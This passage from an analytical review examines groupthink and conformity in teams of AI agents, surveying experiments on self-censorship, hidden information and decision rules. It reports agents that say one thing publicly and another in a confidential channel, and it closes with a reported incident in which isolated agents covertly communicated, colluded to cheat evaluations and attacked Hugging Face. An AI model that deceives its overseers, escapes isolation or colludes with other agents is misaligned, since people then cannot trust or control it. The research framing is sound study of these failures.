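The comparison works only if both replies follow the same input. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of a model 480 cases, on matters such as hiring and workplace safety, to approve, block or send for review. The agents decided alone, then decided again after reading ambiguous comments that the researchers had written to hint at a wrong option. Accuracy fell in all nine models, from 77.6% to 61.2% in Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% in a small Qwen2.5 model. In 67% to 77% of cases, the three Gemini models also misjudged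 what most of their teammates had privately decided, which resembles pluralistic ignorance.

But the researchers never asked for a private answer after the comments, so the comments may have persuaded the agents. Depending on the model, 62% to 100% of the agents that had dropped a correct answer returned to it after seeing their teammates' original decisions. These agents may have misread the group at first, or they may just have followed the three original decisions, which were mostly right.

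### When disagreement has a price

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model played people with different responsibilities who had to decide whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a research manuscript. At every turn, each agent gave a public response and an off-the-record one, and only the public response entered the conversation. Nobody instructed the agents to agree or to persuade each other.

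In some runs, the researchers gave one agent a reason to side with the other, such as a debt to a sponsor or a grant that depended on the relationship. In others, they added background that strengthened the position the agent's role already favoured.

| Background given to the agent | Public and off-the-record decisions differ |
|---|---|
| None beyond its role | 2.8% |
| Background that supports its own position | 0.5% |
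| Background that makes agreement advantageous | 39.9% |

The low rates in the first two rows show that a promise of confidentiality does not by itself make a model change its answer. The 39.9% is an average of very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave different decisions in 9% of turns and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. GPT-5.4 did so in 60% of turns when the reason to agree lay in the past and in 67% when it lay in the future. For Qwen 3.5, the rate fell from 37% to 8% with the same change, so one model's figure may depend heavily on the story around the decision.

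Some agents explained why their public and private responses differed. One wrote in an off-the-record response that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still judged the evidence for the promotion insufficient. Raven and 't Hart described advisers to Nixon and Reagan in much the same way. But a model prompted with a sponsor and a confidential channel may also be following a familiar kind of story, in which a character says one thing in the meeting and another in private. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-the-record responses as beliefs, but their experiment shows that agents will hide a disagreement when their role gives them a motive, which matters to developers who assign such roles.

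The link to a role is even closer in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026). In each of 100 scenarios, YS instructed 16 of 20 agents to privately oppose a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week, while the other four supported it. Across eight models, the opponents conformed in public 64% to 94% of the time. However, YS had also told them that they wanted "to fit in and not be the difficult one", and counted neutral remarks as conformity. When YS removed that goal and a hint that everyone else agreed, the rate was still 52% to 92%.

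YS then had one agent say openly that it had serious concerns and ask whether it was alone. Asch's students made far fewer errors once they had an ally. For seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios, while for GPT-4o it did so in 48%. Since YS wrote the private opinions into the prompts, these results show how models play a reluctant conformist, and are weaker evidence of whether an agent would hide a judgment it had reached by itself.

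### Facts that nobody mentions

An agent can also leave out a fact that would have changed the team's decision. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents must choose between three places of refuge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places have shelter or supplies. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a huge fire has blocked the truck. Each of these facts means little by itself, but together they rule out both the bridge and the tunnel.

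Single agents that had all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, on average across 15 models from 2025 and earlier. Teams that had to pool the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, and teams of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. GPT-4.1 did better than people when each had all the facts (73.3% against 60.4%), but GPT-4.1 teams did worse than human groups after discussion (23.3% against 38.5%). This suggests that the agents reasoned better than people on these tasks but were worse at pooling what they knew, though three tasks are too few for a general comparison.

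To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent include all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams from 3.7% to 92.6% and of Gemini 2.5 Flash teams from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently use the facts once a teammate had mentioned them.

This is not quite self-censorship, because the agents had no doubts to voice. Nobody had told them that their facts differed, so an agent had no particular reason to think its fact was new to the others. Some facts still went unshared under better instructions, though. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when the researchers told the agents that their information differed, and to 46.7% when the researchers told them to share everything.

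A fixed procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1 teams went from 3.7% to 80.0% on the 18 tasks, and two Gemini models ended above 70%. Telling one agent to be adversarial was less reliable. It roughly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams, from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash teams from 88.9% to 30.6%. Discussion also helped larger teams less, adding 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, though only five tasks tested teams of seven.

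As with the human experiments on hidden profiles, these rates do not show how often teams fail in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only its own share.

### How much silence can a team survive?

Both kinds of silence deprive a team of something it needs to correct a mistake. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled this effect in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* to explain why some studies find that discussion improves a team's accuracy while others find no benefit. Their model gives the amount of silence at which a wrong majority becomes permanent.

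In the model, a team chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. Each agent has a private answer, makes a public statement, and sees only its teammates' statements. If most of those statements agree with its private answer, it states that answer. Otherwise, what happens depends on four behaviours.

- **Withholding.** With probability c, the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own.
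- **Internalization.** An agent that has withheld its answer adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a.
- **Reconsideration.** An agent that states its own answer may think again if others disagree. The probability is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it.
- **Correction.** An agent that reconsiders arrives at the right answer with probability r and at the wrong one otherwise.

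The last two also apply to agents on the majority's side who can see a dissenter. They combine into a net correction rate, γ, which is the rate of moving from wrong to right minus the rate of moving from right to wrong:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1).

The threshold comes from the worst case, in which nearly everyone is wrong. Suppose a very large population contains only 100 agents with the right answer, so all 100 face a wrong majority. The researchers' illustrative values, a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, give γ = 0.6. The table shows what happens to the 100 agents in one round at a low and a high withholding rate.

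| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold their answer and adopt the wrong one | −15 | −35 |
| State their answer, reconsider and end up wrong | −14 | −6 |
| Wrong agents who see a correct statement and switch | +56 | +24 |
| Correct agents afterwards | 127 | 83 |

In the fourth row, 70 agents state the right answer at c = 0.3. If four teammates see each statement, that statement makes up a quarter of what each of them sees, so each reconsiders a quarter of the time. The 70 correct statements therefore prompt 70 reconsiderations on average, and 80% of those, or 56, succeed.

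In general, the number of correct agents is multiplied in each round by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if this exceeds 1, which happens when (1 − c)γ is greater than ca. In other words, the dissent that agents voice has to win over more of them than silence loses. The two sides are equal at the critical withholding rate

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With the values above, c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. The factors of 1.27 and 0.83 are slightly too far from 1 because they ignore a delay in the model, where agents respond to statements from the previous round. Including the delay gives about 1.18 and 0.87 but leaves the threshold unchanged.

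In this model, silence alone does not prevent a team from recovering from a wrong majority. If agents never internalize what they say (a = 0), c* is 1, because agents that kept quiet still have the right answer and may state it later. If they always internalize it (a = 1), c* falls to 0.375. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, γ is zero or less and a tiny correct minority cannot grow at any withholding rate. The threshold applies only to recovery from a wrong majority, so a team that starts with enough correct members can still reach the right answer when its withholding rate is above c*.

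### What happened in real teams

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models. In the main task, five agents made a hiring decision after reading a shared briefing that favoured the weaker candidate. Zero to three of the agents had enough private findings to recognise the stronger one. In each of three rounds, an agent posted a recommendation, could disclose one finding, and gave its private answer in response to a separate query. The researchers estimated the rates from these logs. They defined the gain from discussion as the accuracy of the team's final majority minus the accuracy of a vote taken before anyone spoke.

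Some teams were asked for honest answers and told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. Others got a "value cohesion" instruction, which told agents to avoid friction, to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and to expect evaluation on team cohesion as well as correctness. The remaining teams got neither instruction. Withholding was lowest in the teams asked for honesty and highest in those told to value cohesion, and the gain from discussion shrank as withholding rose above a team's threshold. Because the cohesion instruction tells agents to defer, the result mainly shows that they follow instructions, and it is weak evidence about cohesion in Janis's sense.

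Reasoning models withheld less than the older GPT-4o-mini. Their withholding rates were still above their thresholds under all three instructions, because their private answers moved to the majority's so often that the thresholds were low. When the researchers switched reasoning off or to its lowest setting in six models, withholding did not change consistently, but all six gained more from discussion. Agents without reasoning corrected a wrong consensus more often.

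The reasoning models also tended to disclose findings that supported their own recommendation and withhold findings that pointed to the right one. Teams of GPT-4o-mini more often had enough evidence in front of them to settle the question, but they were less likely to draw the right conclusion from it.

The best test of cause and effect controlled the agents' public answers in four models. In one condition, software replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, which forced withholding to zero. In another, it replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, which forced withholding to its maximum. Mansuri and colleagues had recorded their predictions beforehand. As predicted, maximum withholding almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Zero withholding increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash,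 were already posting their private answers, so there was little withholding to remove.

The model's predictions held less consistently on other tasks. On HiddenBench and MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses, the gain again fell as withholding rose above the threshold. On MuSiQue, where a question needs facts from several documents, the relation was unclear. Net correction on MuSiQue was always negative, which sets c* to zero and predicts that no team will recover from a wrong majority, but discussion still produced some gains. The researchers suggest that wrong answers to open-ended questions are split among many versions, so the right answer needs less support to win.

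They also point to a more general gap in the model, which leaves out evidence. Its agents see only how many teammates hold each answer, whereas a real team can recover because someone discloses a decisive fact. This may be why the model ranked teams fairly well but underestimated how often those with a wrong initial majority recovered. HiddenBench suggests that the omission is serious, since forcing agents to disclose facts nearly solved its tasks.

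The account of reconsideration has weak support too. When the researchers shuffled the amount of dissent agents had faced, they found that reconsideration grew in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. GPT-4o-mini's private answers changed whether or not it could see any dissent, which is consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding that agents often change their answers alone. So γ describes how often answers move towards the truth during a discussion, not the effect of hearing a dissenter.

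### What the withholding rate counts

An agent counts towards the "withholding rate" if its previous private answer opposed the majority and it now states the majority's answer. This includes agents whose private answer has also changed, so the measure is broader than its name suggests. Suppose an agent preferred Ann in the last round, then reads two new findings in favour of Ben, whom everyone else recommends, and now prefers Ben both in private and in public. This agent raises the withholding rate even though it has hidden nothing.

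Since a is the share of such agents whose private answer moved too, a stricter rate of self-censorship is about

c(1 − a).

With c = 0.3 and a = 0.5 this is 0.15, half the withholding rate. If one model has c = 0.6 and a = 0.2 and another has c = 0.5 and a = 0.9, their withholding rates are similar, but the first model hides a dissenting answer 48% of the time and the second 5%. The hiring logs show something like this contrast. In most rounds that counted as withholding, the reasoning models' private answer had moved to the majority's and the disclosed evidence pointed the same way. Agents kept a different private answer mainly when they ran on GPT-4o-mini or had the cohesion instruction.

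The stricter rate is only as accurate as the estimate of a, which depends on how the researchers ask for the answers. More agents kept a private answer that differed from the majority's when the public and private answers were requested in a single reply than when they were requested in separate queries. Mansuri and colleagues chose separate queries because a model that has just given one answer tends to keep the other consistent with it. This choice makes agents appear more persuaded and less likely to hide disagreement, especially when they run on weaker models.

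The public query in the hiring task also reminded the agent of its previous recommendation, and the private query did not. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested how seeing its own earlier answer affects an agent. They had three scripted teammates agree on a wrong answer to a question that the agent had already answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Llama 3.1 8B gave in on 90% when it could see its answer and on 71% when it could not. Some of the internalization in the hiring task may therefore come from the missing reminder, and the size and direction of the error could vary by model.

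Chance raises both rates. As in BenchForm, no control run measured how often an agent would have switched to the majority's answer without the majority's influence.

### Does a private answer show a belief?

Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that their agents believe the answers they give in private, which may only reflect the context or the question's framing. They cite, among others, a 2025 letter by Jamie Cummins, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, titled *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. For example, if a query asks an agent to answer "based on the discussion", a reply that matches the majority may be a summary of what the others said.

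Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, checked this by asking agents the same question in several ways. Ten agents discussed factual questions for 16 rounds, and one or three of them were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. After discussions with three adversaries, 58.8% of the other agents gave the false answer when asked to draw on their knowledge and the discussion, and 53.1% did when asked only for their own view. Of the agents that gave the false answer to the first query, 86.4% gave it again to the second.

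The agents could also tell their own answer from the group's. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave a different answer as its own. Most private answers were thus more than summaries of the group's view, though the wording mattered more for some models. The wording lowered the share of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4 and made almost no difference for Mistral Small 3.2.

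Ni and Zou tried to avoid wording altogether by looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. A model has to get from the church to Spain, and then to Madrid. The scripted teammates all said "Rome", and nobody mentioned Spain. The researchers then translated the activations into the words the model was closest to producing, and checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100 when the agent gave in and answered "Rome".

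In Qwen3.5-4B, the missing step appeared there 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place did. The difference was 22 to 24 points in two other models. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. An agent can therefore say "Rome" while still working out a step that leads to "Madrid".

That falls short of a belief, as Ni and Zou acknowledge, since the model may compute "Spain" only because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia. A better test is whether the step still affects the answer. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the missing step, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated place. The effect was smaller in a larger Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama. The step's absence proves little either, since it also nearly vanished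 in three of the models when a coordinator simply ordered the agents to state a given answer.

A private answer is useful to a developer even if we don't claim it reflects what the agent believes. It shows what the agent would have said to a different audience, and if the agents' answers depend on who is listening, the developer can't rely on their agreement.

### Silence or a changed answer?

Huang and colleagues found that agents gave the false answer more often in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly hid their doubts. With three adversaries present, the other agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns and endorsed it in the chat in 19.7%. In the chat they often ignored the claim or hedged, so a reader of the transcript would have underestimated how often they had adopted the false answer.

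Some of this gap comes from the setting, because agents have to answer a private query but not a chat message. An agent that asks a teammate a question has not hidden anything. The lack of a required answer in chat also makes it hard to interpret agents that kept the true answer. They endorsed the false answer in 2.3% of their turns, but they openly rejected it in only 61.9%. In the remaining turns they mostly said nothing about it or treated it as plausible. That looks like self-censorship, though some agents may have moved on to another part of the topic.

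On questions of fact, where disagreeing carries no penalty, recent models are better described as internalizing the group's view than as keeping quiet about their doubts. Three of the four models in the forced-candour test had almost no hidden disagreement, and the reasoning models' private answers usually changed along with their public ones. This doesn't extend to agents whose roles penalize disagreement. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also recent, often told a powerful colleague one thing and wrote another in the confidential channel. The motive a prompt gives a model seems to matter more than the model's age.

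Internalization also has a weaker meaning in these experiments than it did for Janis, who thought members suppressed their critical judgment without noticing. Here it means only that an agent's private answer now matches the group's, which good evidence would also produce. McCauley found both internalization and compliance in the historical cases, and agent teams seem to show both.

Withheld doubts and changed private answers call for different remedies. A confidential vote at the end of a discussion would recover doubts that agents have kept to themselves, but not the original judgments of agents whose private answers have already changed. Among Huang and colleagues' agents, about 80% of the eventual damage had occurred after four rounds of discussion. To keep the original judgments, a developer has to record them before the agents see one another's answers.

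## Have the conditions Janis blamed been tested in agent teams?

Agents converge, and some hide disagreement when their role gives them a reason to. These behaviors alone don't support Janis's theory, because groups can do both for reasons he never proposed. A test of the theory has to change one of the conditions he blamed and check whether the symptoms of groupthink and bad decisions follow. Researchers have done this for a few conditions, usually without having Janis in mind. For others, they have only changed something similar.

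Cohesion is one of the weakly tested conditions. Mansuri and colleagues' "value cohesion" instruction mainly tested whether agents obeyed a prompt. Soffer and colleagues gave their models colour labels, which are closer to Baron's social identification than to the warmth and acceptance Janis described.

### Leadership and status

Of the conditions Janis blamed, a leader who pushed a solution had the most consistent effect in the human experiments. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied almost the reverse arrangement. One representative agent read the opinions of five peers and then decided alone, much as Kennedy listened to the CIA's planners. The peers never saw one another's answers. Some had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the rest answered honestly.

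The questions all had verifiable answers and came from MMLU-Pro, BBQ (a test of social bias), and a test of choosing the right software tool. The representatives ran on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5. With five honest peers, they did about as well as they did alone, or slightly better. One or two misleading peers did little harm to most models, but accuracy fell sharply once three of the five argued for the wrong answer. Gemma 3's accuracy fell below 10% when all five did so. A reasoning model used as the representative was similarly susceptible.

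Following three peers out of five may be reasonable. Suppose that five honest peers answer a question with ten options, that each is right 60% of the time, and that wrong answers are spread randomly over the other nine options. When at least three peers agree, their answer will be right about 99% of the time. Agents built on the same model make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but a representative that has no reason to suspect its peers should still give weight to a majority. The experiment shows how easily someone who controls three of the peers can exploit that trust.

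Ko and colleagues also varied what they call perceived expertise by running the misleading peers on larger or smaller models. Larger models misled the representative more often. But no peer had a title or rank, and a larger model may just write better arguments, so this is weak evidence about status. Peers running on the larger Qwen model sometimes misled a Qwen representative more than GPT-4o peers did. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by text in a style like their own.

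A single misleading peer also did more damage as its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. On the bias questions, the smaller Qwen model lost three to four percentage points. The larger one lost about ten where the text gave enough information to settle the answer, and almost nothing where the text was ambiguous. Longer arguments also contain more reasons, so the representative may have been responding to content as well as length.

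In the condition most like a claim to status, three misleading peers stressed their experience and expertise. This did not further reduce the smaller Qwen model's accuracy, but it made the larger one less accurate on MMLU-Pro and on the ambiguous bias questions, where the largest loss from any style of rhetoric was seven points. When the text settled the answer, the claims made no difference.

Other work comes closer to studying leadership itself. *GILCID* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists group authority, task type and group size among the factors that shape groupthink in teams of agents. "Group authority" could mean a senior member or a group presented as expert, and only a senior member who promotes a solution would match Janis's condition. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) examines medical decisions by teams with a chair and concludes that giving the chair a persona makes the decisions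 less noisy but more biased. Chen and colleagues found that groups led by a senior expert produced less varied research proposals.

These results all suggest that rank matters, but none of the studies repeats Flowers's comparison of leaders who state a preference at the start with leaders who wait. That comparison would be easy to run with agents, and a hidden-profile task would show whether an early statement from the leader keeps facts out of the discussion.

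### Procedure

Janis blamed groupthink partly on the lack of a tradition of methodical procedure. A developer can give a team of agents a procedure directly. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) changed only one part of the procedure, the rule for reaching a decision. Teams of three agents with different expert roles discussed each question. Under three of the seven rules, the agents worked towards one shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the other four they voted, for example by casting one vote each or by dividing 25 points among the proposed answers.

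The table gives average scores for agents running on the small version of Llama 3. The voting column leaves out approval voting, which let agents vote for as many answers as they liked. They often voted for all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision.

| Task | One agent reasoning step by step | Teams that voted | Teams that sought consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
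| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks, where it was 2.8 points better on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, where it was 13.2 points better. The advantage for voting is less general than it looks from the average, because two-thirds of it comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model failed to follow its instructions both when working alone and when seeking consensus. The larger Llama 3 did not have this problem, and the big gain from voting disappeared. On StrategyQA, voting and consensus differed by 0.2 points.

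In the reading task, a demand for agreement sometimes helped. Teams seeking consensus handled questions with no answer in the text better than teams that voted, especially when they had to be unanimous. Voting was better on questions that did have an answer. A unanimity rule therefore seems to have made agents more cautious, which helps only when caution is the right response. Mock juries that had to be unanimous also examined the evidence more thoroughly.

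Designers often build concurrence-seeking into a team. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) classifies debates between agents by how they end and puts 20.6% under consensus, meaning that the agents deliberate until they all give the same answer. These teams are instructed to seek agreement, whereas Janis's committees did so without being asked, so finding concurrence-seeking in a team's transcript is not evidence of cohesion or stress.

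Kaesberg and colleagues also tested something like Janis's "second-chance" meeting by asking agents whether they wanted to challenge the team's final answer. Agents who could read the whole discussion challenged it about 10% less often than agents who saw only the answer, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. That could mean that the discussion contained good reasons or that it discouraged objections. The challenges did not improve the answers in either case, and they made 3% of answers worse on the reasoning tasks. But when the researchers planted bad answers, agents challenged 75% of the wrong ones and 99% of the irrelevant ones.

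Changes that kept agents apart worked better. On StrategyQA, having every agent draft an answer before the discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Letting agents see only one another's latest solutions, with no discussion, raised it by 7.4 points in teams that voted. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. But agents told to be critical gave answers just as varied as those from the no-discussion method, and their accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, so variety cannot fully explain the gains. Perhaps an agent told to criticise abandons good answers as readily as bad ones.

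Accuracy on StrategyQA drifted slightly downwards as the number of discussion rounds before the vote rose from one to ten, apart from a jump at the tenth round. It drifted slightly upwards as the number of agents increased.

Of the conditions Janis blamed, procedure has the clearest experimental evidence in agent teams, especially if we include the fixed procedure Li and colleagues used to get agents to share their facts. However, the effect depends on the task, whereas Janis thought methodical procedure was a general safeguard. Kaesberg and colleagues also measured accuracy and similarity, not symptoms of groupthink, so their results cannot show that a bad procedure causes harm through groupthink.

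### Homogeneity

Copies of one model are about as alike as members of a group can be. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had a team of ten copies of a small model, without roles or a leader, answer hard mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) and hard academic questions (MMLU-Hard). In the debate condition, each agent answered, then revised its answer twice after reading the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In a control condition, each agent revised its answer twice without seeing the others' answers. The team's answer was the most common one.

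| Task | Model | Agreement with debate | Agreement without | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5 | 83.5% | 73.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 | 67.6% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 | 42.3% | 55.2% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 81.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 | 79.6% | 64.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
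| MMLU-Hard | Ministral 3 | 83.5% | 84.1% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Debate was never more accurate than having agents revise alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Llama's accuracy differences were not statistically significant. Debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points in Qwen and Llama but not in Ministral. Another control gave agents reasoning about unrelated problems. On GSM-Hard, Qwen teams did better with the unrelated reasoning (63.2%) than with their teammates' reasoning about the problem they were solving.

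This is good evidence that identical small agents gain nothing from an unstructured debate. The experiment did not test whether homogeneity is to blame, because every team was homogeneous, and teams of different models might have done as badly. The closest it came was raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, which makes a model's answers more random. Agreement before the debate fell by 8.9 points on GSM-Hard and 3.1 on MMLU-Hard, but agreement at the end was statistically the same, so the debate erased the extra variety. But random variety is a poor substitute for the kind Janis had in mind, which came from members with different backgrounds and knowledge.

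### Insulation, threat and low self-esteem

No published experiment appears to vary whether an agent team is insulated from outsiders, faces an outside threat, or has recently failed, though some change something related. In one version of their challenge test, Kaesberg and colleagues gave agents extra material from Wikipedia, which slightly reduced the team's insulation but had no noticeable effect. However, Janis's outsiders were people like Chester Bowles, who knew about the plan and thought it was wrong, and an encyclopedia article doesn't provide that kind of objection.

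Janis gave task difficulty as one of three sources of low self-esteem. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave every team hard questions, so they could not measure the effect of difficulty. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman's experiment with line-ups suggests that difficulty could matter a great deal, since raising the stakes increased conformity only when the task was hard.

Stress raises a further problem. A researcher can write into a prompt that a city is under attack and that the team's last three plans failed, then measure whether the agents search less widely. If they do, they may be under something like stress, or they may be imitating how people under attack behave in the text they learned from. The same doubt applies to agents that act like reluctant conformists. The cause may not matter for predicting what a team will do, but it matters for knowing whether Janis's explanation applies to agents.

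### Studies that report groupthink

Researchers who say they have found groupthink in agents have mostly measured something narrower. Lin and colleagues set out to test for it directly, using a framework of five measures based on the classical theory and on experiments with people. The measures cover three phenomena that the researchers associate with groupthink: group polarization, pressure to conform, and the spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority speak less, so that their view looks rarer than it is and others fall silent too. Lin and colleagues conclude that groups of agents show human-like groupthink dynamics, with systematic shifts in decisions and in the positions agents express, and they propose two ways to reduce groupthink without retraining the models.

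Polarization is a doubtful measure of groupthink. It is not among Janis's eight symptoms, though *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021) calls it a direct, immediate consequence of groupthink. It can also be the right response to new evidence. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that agents in simulated discussions polarized less, by 0.23 points on the rating scale, when their instructions included "You would rather not be the one holding the group up." Four other rules that should have increased polarization, such as exposure to persuasive arguments, had no established effect. If pressure to conform reduces polarization, a study that counts both as signs of groupthink is adding up measures that can move in opposite directions.

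The spiral of silence and pressure to conform are closer to Janis's list. They correspond roughly to self-censorship, the illusion of unanimity and direct pressure on dissenters. However, a team's decision can shift without getting worse, as when the team moves from a wrong answer to a right one.

Bertalanič and Fortuna use "groupthink" differently, to mean high agreement on wrong answers. Agents can reach such agreement without influencing one another. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents agreed 81.7% of the time when each revised alone, and a third of those teams' answers were wrong.

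They also report that agents adopted the majority's previous answer up to 85.5% of the time. They describe this as agents abandoning their own reasoning, but their other figures make that unlikely. The 85.5% is for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where a single agent answered 57.3% of the questions correctly before any debate, and an agent with a correct answer kept it 87.1% of the time after seeing its peers' answers. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about half of all agents started with a correct answer and kept it. The 85.5% probably includes agents that already held the majority's answer, so it does not measure how often agents conformed.

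They also measure how often at least one of the ten agents gave the right answer while the team's vote was wrong. In the worst case this happened on 32.3% of problems, and they conclude that teams discard knowledge their members have. On MMLU-Hard, such knowledge is hard to distinguish from guessing, because each question has four options and ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. The mathematics problems are better evidence, because an agent is unlikely to guess a large integer by luck. In 100 cases, Ministral teams solved a problem when the agents revised their answers alone but failed after debating it. In 56 of those cases, most of the agents had been right before the debate began.

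Some of that loss may be a measurement error. The researchers limited Ministral's answers on the mathematics problems to 350 tokens. Under the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of its answers were unusable, because reading its peers' reasoning made the model write past the limit. They raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but kept it for the mathematics problems.

The confidence ratings roughly test for one of Janis's symptoms, the illusion of invulnerability. After debating MMLU-Hard questions, Qwen agents rated their confidence at 95.1% on average and were right 59.9% of the time. Agents that had revised alone were 93.5% confident and right 62.2% of the time, so the group added little to the model's overconfidence.

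The table sets these studies against what a test of Janis's theory would need. It includes Mansuri and colleagues' hiring experiment.

| Study | Antecedent varied | Symptom measured | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Group authority, if it means a leader's | Silence and pressure to conform | Shifts in decisions, which need not be errors |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | None; randomness of the answers instead | Only agreement and stated confidence | Accuracy |
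| Ko and colleagues | None; number, ability and style of misleading peers instead | None | Accuracy |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Procedure | None | Accuracy |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Cohesion, as an instruction | Self-censorship | Accuracy |

None of these studies tests the whole chain that the strong reading requires. On the weak reading, which accepts some of the symptoms, Lin and colleagues have a fair claim because they looked for more than one sign of groupthink in the same groups. Bertalanič and Fortuna's claim is weaker, since agreement on a wrong answer is an outcome, not a symptom. Only Mansuri and colleagues, who do not set out to diagnose groupthink, have a clear entry in every column, but they cover one antecedent and one symptom, while Janis listed seven antecedents and eight symptoms.

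### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

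SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes agents that gave themselves names and roles and formed a "collective" that put the group's objectives above ethical concerns and their own goals. This sounds like the cohesion and belief in the group's own morality that Janis described, but his groups never considered the ethics because they thought they were in the right, which is different from weighing an ethical concern and setting it aside. Raven's runaway norm, a group standard that escalates, might fit at least as well as groupthink.

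Some agents also objected. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another, which had contributed to the attack, vetoed one of the plans. Open objections that change what a group does are the opposite of self-censorship. The other agents that stayed out, about 500 in all, are harder to interpret. They may have had doubts, but an agent that never read the relevant messages or had run out of time would also have stayed out. Counting them as dissenters would be a guess, as would counting the 700 as true believers.

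Anyone who diagnoses groupthink here is in the same position as Janis was with the Bay of Pigs. The case is famous because it ended badly, and everyone who reads the messages knows how it ended. The record was also selected around the failure. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as belonging to the incident.

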